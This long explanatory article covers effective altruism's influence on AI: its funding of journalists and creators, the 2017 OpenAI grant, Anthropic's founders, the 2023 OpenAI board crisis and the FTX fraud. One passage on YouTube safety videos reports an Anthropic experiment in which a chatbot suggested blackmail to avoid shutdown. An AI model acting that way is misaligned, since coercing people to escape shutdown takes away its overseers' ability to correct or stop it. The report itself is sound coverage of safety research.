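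In 2026 the New York Post claimed that effective altruism had "embedded over 80 journalists in mainstream newsrooms". A blogger who supports the movement replied in *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece* that whether there are 80 such journalists depends on how one counts. The Post's example of journalists placed in newsrooms was the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose fundraising plan gave its size as 16 fellows a year, rising to 20 in 2026, which makes 36 people across the two groups. To get past 80, the Post probably had to add earlier fellows, reporters who had received grants, or journalists who merely sympathise with effective altruism. The article also discussed the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, who has recommended malaria charities to his readers but whom nobody placed at the newspaper. The figure therefore can't be the number of reporters the movement's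 donors were paying to work in newsrooms at one time.

Other funders pay for reporting on AI. The Pulitzer Center, whose programme focuses on holding the makers and users of AI to account, has supported 27 journalists since 2022.

### Paid online creators

Some AI safety groups have turned from officials and newspapers to the general public. The Philadelphia Inquirer calls this a change of strategy after wealthy donors spent a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars trying to convince elite institutions. In Berkeley, the Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced video makers for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their output in that time was about AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a similar programme and planned to spend $100,000 a month on it. The institute's largest known gift came from cryptocurrency rather than Open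 Philanthropy, so the programme's funding is not simply effective altruist money.

Campaign groups reach far more people by paying established creators than by publishing only on their own channels. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got about 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026. A video it paid another YouTube channel to make got 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, Hank Green's science programme, got 1.8 million. Green himself said he leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

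Seeking an audience can distort the message. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. The video then got 10 million views.

Views are poor evidence of persuasion. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to human relationships. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI might destroy humanity, but people can believe this and still worry more about their jobs.

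## Ties to AI companies and the OpenAI board crisis

People connected with effective altruism also tried to influence AI from inside the companies that build it. Open Philanthropy gained a seat on OpenAI's board in 2017, and in 2021 several people close to the movement founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. Critics have attacked these ties for opposite reasons. When OpenAI's directors fired its chief executive in November 2023, many people in the technology industry accused effective altruists of trying to wreck a successful company. Campaigners for a halt to AI think the movement is too friendly with these companies to stop them.

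### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit in its second year. The grant came with no shares, but Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) justifies the grant more by the partnership with OpenAI than by the money. Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with a leading research group trying to build transformative AI, and thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly fitted that description. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group working only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and encourage research on alignment, meaning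 how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

OpenAI had originally asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing the larger partnership. When OpenAI launched, it wanted to spread AI as widely as possible, while Open Philanthropy thought it might be necessary to keep some breakthroughs secret. By 2017, Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement between them about strategy.

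Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers when it singled out OpenAI and DeepMind, so at least two of those advisers worked for the organisation it funded. It deserves credit for disclosing this conflict of interest, but the conflict remained.

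Some people who shared Open Philanthropy's worries about AI objected at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that the money mattered little to OpenAI and that the real benefit was a public endorsement from a funder known for taking the dangers of AI seriously.

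Critics have since argued that the grant helped speed up AI. OpenAI's founding donors had pledged up to $1 billion, so it would probably have found the money elsewhere or raised its next round sooner. But the less OpenAI needed the money, the more the case for the grant depends on what Karnofsky achieved as a director. Open Philanthropy said it would ask whether the partnership had made "concrete differences" to what OpenAI did. The grant's defenders have given few public examples, partly because directors must keep company business confidential.

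### Anthropic's founders and first investors

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021, promising to put safety first. They had also quarrelled with OpenAI's leaders about who should run OpenAI. In a 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*), OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever was asked about Dario's attempt to take charge of all research and have Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, fired. Sutskever, who had been on the other side of the dispute, said his overall sense was that Dario's conditions were unfair.

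Anthropic's early money came largely from people who also funded AI safety research. Jaan Tallinn led its first investment round, of $124 million, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. In 2022 FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried led a second round of $580 million, about $500 million of it from FTX. FTX's investment was more than fifteen times what the FTX Future Fund is estimated to have given to AI safety by that August. The administrators of the bankrupt exchange sold the shares in 2024.

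Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021. He is married to Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, and also works at the company, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Dario Amodei was among the first 50 people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company but can appoint directors. In 2025 they included Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

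Vox Media describes Anthropic's outlook as "heavily informed" by effective altruism. Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist. But Anthropic shared donors, friends and at least one senior official with the movement.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI had created a commercial arm in 2019 to raise money, but the non-profit's board still controlled it. Most of the directors were independent and owned no shares, so they could put the organisation's mission ahead of profit. Three directors had left earlier in 2023. The remaining six were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Brockman, who chaired the board; Sutskever; and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

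On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had removed Altman because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman lost his position as chair but was supposed to keep his job. He resigned within hours, according to Fortune (2023).

Over the weekend the company's executives and investors pressed for Altman's return. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley later testified that the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies. On Sunday night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch.

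Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to run a new AI department, as Good Morning America reported. On Monday 20 November, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* quotes the letter's complaint that the directors "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". By that evening 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati and Sutskever were among them.

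On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. D'Angelo stayed on as a director, and the technology executive Bret Taylor and former US treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him.

| Voted to remove Altman | Position | Known tie to effective altruism | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | None | Lost his board seat; left OpenAI in May 2024 |
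| Adam D'Angelo | Head of Quora, a question-and-answer website | None | Stayed on the board |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at CSET, the Georgetown think tank | Former Open Philanthropy employee; CSET's main funder was Open Philanthropy | Resigned |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Former trustee of the charity behind the Centre for Effective Altruism | Resigned |

### Was it an "EA coup"?

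Those who call Altman's firing an "EA coup" claim that directors loyal to effective altruism removed him because he was building powerful AI too fast. Two of the four directors who removed him had clear ties to the movement. A month before the firing, Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director.

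The two directors with ties to the movement, Toner and McCauley, could not have removed Altman alone. Removing him took four votes on the six-member board, and Altman and Brockman were very unlikely to vote for it, so Sutskever and D'Angelo both had to agree as well.

Later testimony suggests that Sutskever started the process that led to Altman's removal. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026, Toner told the court that it began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown*. In his deposition, he said he had waited because he needed a board on which most directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". He had one after the departures in 2023.

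After the independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever rarely dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023 and had at one point supported removing Toner from the board, so he seems unlikely to have plotted with her.

The others gave similar reasons. In Fortune (2024), Toner denied that a technical advance had frightened the board, and accused Altman of withholding information for years and sometimes of "outright lying". She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Murati, who had no known role in the movement, testified that Altman told one person one thing and "completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). McCauley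 told the court of "buckets of concerns" about Altman's leadership.

Altman denied the accusation, testifying that he "was not trying to deceive the board," California Insider reported. The jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't settle who was telling the truth.

The law firm WilmerHale investigated the firing for OpenAI's new board, interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firing resulted from a loss of trust between the directors and Altman, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale concluded that the directors had the right to dismiss Altman but that his conduct did not require it. The directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond.

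OpenAI never released the full report (OODAloop, 2024), and the board that commissioned it was formed as a result of Altman's return. This is a reason to be cautious about the report's conclusions on Altman, but less of a reason to doubt its finding about safety, which matches what the directors who fired him have said.

Safety still played some part in the board's decision to remove Altman. One of the lies Sutskever alleged in his memo was about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, needed OpenAI's safety review. McCauley testified that she doubted whether the board was really overseeing the company at a time when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. A director who thinks AI could be catastrophic has more reason than most to insist on honesty from the person building it. This could explain why the directors took Altman's alleged lies so seriously, even though no dangerous product led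 them to act.

Sutskever's evidence also shows that some of the preparation was weak. He had not asked the people named in the memo whether Murati's accounts were right, and he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He said the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced.

The merger call is the most suggestive evidence for the coup theory. Sutskever testified that Anthropic's leaders proposed merging with OpenAI and taking over its leadership. He said he was "very unhappy" about the idea and that Toner seemed the most supportive of the directors. He didn't know which side had made contact first. Marketing AI Institute quotes Toner as replying that she hadn't arranged the call and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support. Even by Sutskever's account, the talks began after the firing and ended almost immediately because of practical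 obstacles.

OpenAI's lawyers had a strong incentive to prove a connection. At the deposition, one of them asked Sutskever about each link in a chain from Toner to Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei and Anthropic, and then whether any director had heard from Anthropic that month. Sutskever said he had heard speculation but nothing definite. The testimony shows that several of these people knew each other well, but it contains no evidence that Open Philanthropy, Anthropic or anyone else in the movement planned Altman's removal.

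### Why the movement took the blame

The board gave one short reason for dismissing Sam Altman, the most famous person in AI, and added little in public while he fought to return. Toner gave a fuller account six months later. During the crisis, the public couldn't read Sutskever's memo, but anyone could look up Toner's and McCauley's careers and find the link to effective altruism. The movement was also an easy target because FTX had collapsed a year earlier.

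A remark by Toner made the accusation easier to believe. At a meeting after the firing, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, which would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. The employees repeated the remark in their letter, and the Associated Press reported it that Monday in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023).

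Her answer had some basis in OpenAI's mission, which was to ensure that advanced AI benefits everyone. Its charter also promised to stop competing with another careful project that was closer to success, and to help it instead. A non-profit with that purpose could, in principle, do more good by closing. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which this would be right, but he thought the situation in November 2023 was far less extreme. To employees who were about to lose their jobs, it sounded as though a director would destroy their company because of a theory.

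Many of the employees also owned shares that they hoped to sell soon, so the 97% who signed were not neutral judges of Altman's honesty. But the letter still showed that the directors had almost no support in the company they governed. Whatever the directors' reasons, any investor could conclude that directors who cared about AI risk and owned no shares might destroy a valuable business over a weekend.

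The movement also lost influence over OpenAI. Rosie Campbell, who worked there on preparing for the risks of artificial general intelligence, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". OpenAI disbanded her team in 2024, along with its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping much more capable systems under human control. Campbell left because she couldn't see another job there that would let her do the same work.

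### The charge of being too close

People who want AI development to stop or slow down criticize effective altruists for very different reasons. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that they are now too entangled with AI companies to stop them, and too willing to let AI systems inherit the future. He wants humanists, people who put humanity's own future first, to take the lead instead.

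Critics object partly because the career advice and fellowships that bring people into AI safety also bring them into Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the safety researcher Daniel Filan compares this to a world in which the three biggest oil companies were all founded by people very worried about climate change, and suggests that something would seem to have gone wrong.

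An employee who worries about AI can argue for caution inside a company, but has reasons not to attack it in public, since friends and future employers are often in the same small field. A movement with many such members will find it harder to campaign against the companies, even if each member would accept a pause.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, warns in *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Utilitarians judge actions by the total welfare they produce. If software could be happy and its happiness counted as much as a person's, a universe of happy machines might contain far more welfare than any human civilisation could.

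This would be dangerous. Suppose someone values a universe of happy AIs at ten times a good human future, and a reckless project has a 20% chance of producing that universe and an 80% chance of destroying everything. The project's expected value is two good human futures, while playing safe guarantees only one, so this person would accept the 80% chance of losing everything.

But the calculation assumes that caution rules out the universe of happy AIs. If people could reach it safely by taking an extra century, waiting would be worth nearly ten human futures, and a utilitarian should insist on it. A century is very little compared with the billions of years longtermists consider. Hendrycks's warning therefore applies best to people who think almost any advanced AI would be happy, or who don't expect a second chance. It is unclear how many employees of AI companies hold such views, and many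 effective altruists work on AI safety because they think human extinction would be a disaster.

Hendrycks has ties to the world he criticises. His centre has received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, and he has advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

### Shares in Anthropic

The newest version of the charge concerns the many employees of AI companies who have promised part of their shares to charity. Pirate Wires (2026), a publication hostile to the movement, reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to go public within a year. It estimated that, at prices above the companies' latest valuations, the pledged shares would be worth well over $100 billion. Coefficient Giving expects to make roughly $1 billion in AI safety grants in 2026, so that sum would fund grants at the same rate for about a century.

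Not all of this money would go to effective altruist causes, let alone to AI safety, and share prices could fall before anyone sells, but even a tenth of it would be far more than the field has ever had. Torres (2026), a philosopher who once belonged to the movement and is now one of its fiercest critics, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. Torres expects the company's stock market listing to bring the movement billions of dollars and finds this alarming.

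Employees who promise their shares to charity still have a conflict of interest. Suppose an employee has pledged $10 million of Anthropic stock, and a proposed law to slow AI would cut the share price by 30%. The charities would lose $3 million, though the employee would lose nothing personally. Someone who believes those charities save lives, or reduce the risk of extinction, has an unselfish reason to hope the law fails. The organisations expecting the donations have the same reason.

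Some effective altruists worry that these donations will change the field without anybody giving an order. An Anthropic employee is likely to admire research that improves Anthropic's models, or tests that fit its safety policies, and is less likely to support a group that wants to shut the company down. If hundreds of donors choose this way, the best-funded groups will be those the company finds acceptable, and young researchers will notice this when deciding where to work.

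This is a prediction, and the donors may not all behave the same way. According to Pirate Wires, more than 1,200 OpenAI and Anthropic employees signed a statement in July 2026 urging the White House to slow their own companies down. Many of them presumably owned shares that could lose value if the government agreed. Signing a statement is a smaller commitment than funding a campaign for a slowdown, but it is evidence that owning shares hasn't stopped insiders from asking for restraint.

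### Funders and protest

Campaigners for a pause want public pressure and have had little help from the field's main funders. In March 2026 a protest called Stop the AI Race took place outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. Transformer put the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, most of them white men. One demand was that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else does. The speakers included Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

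For years most of the AI safety field preferred to work through researchers, executives and officials rather than campaign publicly. Some argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to those that could be shamed, which would help less careful rivals, and that public attention might itself start a race to build advanced AI. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought the danger to a wide readership in 2014 and helped inspire the founding of OpenAI the following year.

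Funders also worry about being blamed for what campaigners say or do. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its director of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had emerged of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and the man arrested for it had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all other violence.

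Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's general support for regulation, and that a badly run mass movement could lose both. Such a movement might also win limits on data centres or protections for children while dropping its demands about extinction risk.

Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, calls this attitude "anti-politics". He argues that Congress will pass laws on AI anyway, and that organised groups will decide what goes into them. Some people who once relied on quiet persuasion now agree. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky met Senator Bernie Sanders in Berkeley in February 2026, and Soares has toured the country to promote their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

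None of this proves that funders avoid protest to protect AI companies, because a funder with no ties to Anthropic could have the same worries about violence or loss of credibility. But people who invest in Anthropic, or have friends there, may find those worries more convincing than they otherwise would.

### Have insiders made AI safer?

Defenders of these ties usually reply that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better for careful people to be involved. Open Philanthropy made this argument in 2017. It expected companies to do much of the important research and thought safety work would become more respectable if leading researchers at those companies did it.

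In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train an AI system by asking people which of two results they preferred. Companies later used the method to make chatbots follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. Safety researchers inside AI companies can also study new models earlier than outsiders usually can.

The same research also made the products better. ChatGPT relied on it, and a chatbot that follows instructions is both safer and much easier to sell than one that ignores them. Amodei also helped build GPT-2, an early language model, partly because he wanted a system that could hold a meaningful conversation about human values. That work helped show that larger models were much more capable, which encouraged developers to build them. Anthropic then gave OpenAI another strong competitor. Insiders may have made each model safer while speeding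 up the development of more powerful ones.

Anthropic's record on regulation is mixed too. In 2024 it objected to parts of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, including a provision that allowed action against a company before any harm had occurred. After legislators weakened the bill, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. Anthropic's supporters can point out that most of the industry opposed the bill outright, while critics can argue that a company founded on fear of AI should have wanted the stronger version.

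Judging the insiders' overall effect means guessing what would have happened without them. If a company could easily have hired equally good engineers who didn't care about safety, the insiders did little to speed it up, and any precautions they secured were a gain. If their talent and reputation were hard to replace, they may have done more to speed up AI than to make it safer. The early OpenAI researchers were unusually talented, so the second possibility is more plausible for them than for someone who joins a safety team of hundreds today.

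Campaigners see the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 as evidence that influence from within AI companies fails when it matters most. The directors had full legal power over OpenAI but lost control of it in five days because the staff and investors could take the company's value elsewhere. The crisis was a poor test, however, because the directors had prepared badly and were not trying to stop a dangerous model. Directors who did want to stop one would still need to have won over many of the staff and investors beforehand.

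## The collapse of FTX and what it did to the movement's reputation

By the time OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman in November 2023, many people already connected effective altruism with a huge fraud. FTX, one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, had gone bankrupt a year earlier, owing its customers more than $8 billion that it could not repay. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's best-known member and one of its largest donors.

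### How Bankman-Fried became the public face

William MacAskill met Bankman-Fried in 2013, or in 2012 by Torres's account, when Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried*, MacAskill convinced him that he could do the most good by taking a highly paid job in finance and giving the money away. Effective altruists call this "earning to give". Bankman-Fried became a trader at Jane Street. In autumn 2017 he and Tara Mac Aulay, a former head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, started the cryptocurrency trading firm Alameda Research.

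Alameda relied on the movement from the beginning. Almost all its early staff were effective altruists, and the founders planned to donate half the profits. Luke Ding, a donor to effective altruist causes, invested $6 million, and Jaan Tallinn lent the firm $110 million worth of the cryptocurrency Ether. People who knew the firm told TIME that raising nearly as much elsewhere would have taken months and meant accepting worse terms.

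Bankman-Fried founded FTX in spring 2019 and soon became a billionaire. In "Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism", a January 2022 episode of the podcast *Conversations with Tyler*, the economist Tyler Cowen introduced him as perhaps "the world's leading practitioner of earning money to give it away". Bankman-Fried told Cowen that most people now thought effective altruism had enough money, because of his own fortune and Dustin Moskovitz's. He disagreed and said he could see ways to spend billions of dollars a year extremely well.

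The FTX Future Fund opened the next month. It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year and said it could give as much as $1 billion, more than a third of all that Open Philanthropy had ever given. The philosopher Nick Beckstead ran the fund with a small team that included MacAskill. The first round drew about 1,700 applications. By TIME's count, the fund gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in under nine months. About $33 million of this went to organisations connected to MacAskill, including $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. When MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future* that August, Bankman-Fried hosted the celebratory dinner at a New York restaurant where the menu cost $438 a head.

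### The bankruptcy and the grantees

FTX's customers deposited money to trade with, but Bankman-Fried let Alameda use billions of dollars of it for its own trading, investments and political donations. In early November 2022, news about Alameda's finances alarmed customers, who withdrew their money until FTX could pay no more. It filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid* (McGreevy, 2026) reports that an appeals court upheld both the conviction and the sentence. According to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026), he had applied for a presidential pardon the same week.

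The Future Fund's team resigned the day before the bankruptcy. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of the grants it had promised. Non-profits were soon "scrambling to replace millions in grant commitments", according to Deccan Herald's *FTX's collapse casts a pall on a philanthropy movement*.

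The bankruptcy estate could also try to reclaim money that grantees had already received, to repay FTX's creditors. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, made the largest known repayment in the movement. Its *EV updates* reports that its British and American arms paid the estate $26,786,503, which was everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) reports that the British charity returned $4.2 million of this, which leaves about $22.5 million for the American one.

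Effective Ventures also decided to break itself up. Its shared legal structure had let new projects start quickly, but after FTX collapsed, a lawsuit or scandal involving one project could threaten all the others. The Centre for Effective Altruism, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can were to become independent organisations with their own boards.

### The double-or-nothing bet

After the collapse, people went back to Bankman-Fried's conversation with Cowen for clues to how he thought. Cowen had asked whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about the welfare of society. A risk-neutral person judges a gamble only by its average result. Bankman-Fried answered, "Yes, that I feel very strongly about."

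Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing it, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said he would, assuming humanity would never have settled the second Earth anyway, since otherwise a copy might not double the value. When Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead end in "an enormously valuable existence".

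If the present Earth has a value of 1, playing one round is worth 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02 on average, or 2% more than refusing. A player who wins then has 2 and can either keep it or play another round, worth 0.51 × 4 = 2.04 on average. Every further round offers the same 2% average gain, so someone who maximises expected value never has a reason to stop.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Value if something is left | Expected value |
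|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1 in 706,000 | about 1 million | 1.49 |
| 50 | 1 in 420 trillion | about 1,100 trillion | 2.69 |

Each round raises the expected value because a win doubles the prize, while the chance of still having anything falls by slightly less than half. But over many rounds, that expected value comes entirely from winning every time, which will almost certainly not happen. The chance of surviving two rounds is only 26%, and it shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. A player who keeps betting because each bet raises the expected value will therefore lose everything with a probability of 100%.

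*Flipping out*, a post on the EA Forum, defends the bet. It argues that people have terrible intuitions about such cases and that the paradox disappears for anyone who fully accepts the premise, including that the world after a win really is twice as good. The argument works for any fixed number of rounds, since someone who cares only about the average outcome should prefer 50 rounds to none. It fails for a player with no plan to stop, because that player never keeps the winnings.

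Investors avoid ruin by risking only part of their money. The Kelly criterion, a formula for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run, gives 2% of one's wealth for a double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* observes that most people prefer to risk only a fifth to a half of the Kelly amount, here 0.4% to 1% of their wealth. Caroline Ellison, who later ran Alameda, wrote that her blog "endorses double-or-nothing coin flips and high leverage", and that people who refused such bets were "lame and not EAs".

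A donor has reason to take more risk than a selfish investor. A second million dollars improves a rich person's life much less than the first, but a second million spent on bednets saves about as many lives as the first. This reasoning applies best to small donors, whose losses hardly affect the total given to a cause. But Bankman-Fried was paying for much of the movement's expansion, so hundreds of projects would lose their funding at once if he lost everything.

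### Did the ideas lead to the fraud?

Critics can connect effective altruism to the crime by reasoning that if only total welfare matters, a promise to customers has no weight of its own. Gambling with their deposits can then have a positive expected value if the fortune might pay for enormous good. Bankman-Fried agreed with Cowen that he was a "fairly pure" utilitarian. Commenting on the Future Fund's resignation statement, a former colleague at Alameda described in him "an inclination to see the ends as justifying the means" and a belief that rules did not apply to him. Torres goes further and writes that the movement "produced" Bankman-Fried.

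MacAskill replied that Bankman-Fried had not embodied the movement's morals, according to Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried’s ethics in 2018*. The former colleague didn't blame effective altruism either. The colleague wrote that Bankman-Fried had always seemed more interested in power than in doing good, but warned readers not to give this impression much weight. Bankman-Fried had probably also encountered utilitarian ideas before he met MacAskill. His mother, a Stanford law professor, is a well-known consequentialist, meaning she holds that only the results of an action make it right or wrong.

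The timing of the crime somewhat supports a more ordinary motive. Another forum post on the fraud, *To what extent and how did EA indirectly contribute to...*, dates the crucial decisions to the second half of June 2022, when a large cryptocurrency fund had just collapsed and Alameda's lenders were demanding their money back. A businessman could take customers' money to save his company without any theory about the far future. But prosecutors dated the fraud from 2019, when FTX was new and faced no such crisis, so panic can't explain all of it.

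The fraud was also a bad bet by utilitarian standards. When FTX failed, about $50 of customers' money was missing for every dollar the Future Fund had given away. The bankruptcy administrators eventually recovered enough to repay most customers what their accounts had been worth in dollars in November 2022, but Bankman-Fried could not have counted on that. Careful utilitarians have long warned that people who break the rules for the greater good usually misjudge the consequences.

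Some effective altruists thought this defence was too easy. Commenting on the resignation statement, they pointed out that Bankman-Fried probably didn't think he was violating his principles. Someone who has persuaded himself that he is saving the world will misjudge the odds in his own favour, and expected-value reasoning contains nothing to correct the mistake. One commenter suggested a long checklist and a review by outsiders before anyone breaks an ordinary moral rule to achieve a good result. A flat ban on lying and stealing would be simpler and harder for a clever person to argue around.

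The movement's ideas made extreme risk-taking look admirable, at least in Bankman-Fried's circle, but thousands of people hold the same ideas without committing fraud. The movement's practical help to him is much easier to establish than the influence of its ideas. Effective altruists gave him career advice, employees, starting capital and a reputation for selflessness. Whatever he believed, he needed all of these to build his companies.

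### What the leaders knew

Colleagues had warned effective altruism's leaders about Bankman-Fried's honesty years before FTX collapsed. By early 2018 Alameda's managers didn't know how much money the firm had and lacked a full record of its trades. One former colleague estimated that Alameda had made $10 million to $30 million by exploiting cryptocurrency prices in Japan, then lost nearly all of it through bad trades and mismanagement.

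That April, four executives, including Mac Aulay, offered to buy Bankman-Fried out if he resigned as chief executive. In a planning document that TIME obtained, they accused him of "gross negligence" and of misreporting numbers, and wrote that he would "distort the truth for his own gain". He refused, and all four left, along with about half of the firm's 30 employees.

According to four people who knew about the conversations, Mac Aulay and others told MacAskill, Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky that Bankman-Fried was dishonest, had taken sole ownership of the firm after promising to share it, and had inappropriate relationships with subordinates. Naia Bouscal, a former Alameda engineer and a close friend of Mac Aulay's, recalled that MacAskill "basically took Sam's side". In emails from the end of 2018, another senior effective altruist wrote that MacAskill had dismissed such concerns as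 "rumor".

Bankman-Fried left the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2019, and the centre did not tell TIME why. MacAskill continued to support him. When Elon Musk was buying Twitter in 2022, MacAskill offered to introduce him to Bankman-Fried. Musk asked whether MacAskill would vouch for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill answered, "Very much so!"

Mac Aulay, who co-founded Alameda with Bankman-Fried, and others had reportedly warned MacAskill and Beckstead that he was dishonest. The leaders had some reasons to doubt these warnings. Mac Aulay had made enemies during her time at the centre, so a few of them distrusted her account. Another employee who left Alameda in 2018 has disputed parts of the story that later circulated online, and wrote that there was "no elaborate conspiracy". Nobody who gave a warning alleged a specific crime or foresaw a fraud on this scale. Professional investors,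 who put far more money into FTX than effective altruists did, missed it too. But the warnings gave MacAskill and Beckstead more reason for suspicion than most outside investors had.

MacAskill and Beckstead declined to answer TIME's questions because an independent investigation was under way. Effective Ventures had hired the law firm Mintz, which conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the fraud. Effective Ventures didn't publish the details, saying that doing so might expose people who had spoken in confidence and would waive legal privileges. Outsiders can't learn from Mintz's finding what the leaders did with the warnings of 2018, or why they promoted Bankman-Fried afterwards.

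The Charity Commission, Britain's charity regulator, also investigated. It found that the British charity's trustees had acted quickly and diligently after the collapse, and it found no evidence of an unmanaged conflict of interest over FTX's money. It was less positive about the earlier years, when one trustee ran FTX's foundation and another advised the Future Fund, so it was sometimes unclear which organisation they were acting for. Both resigned during the inquiry. The Commission also found that the charity did not require new trustees to disclose possible conflicts until October 2022 and had no dedicated finance team before that year.

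### An abbey and an old email

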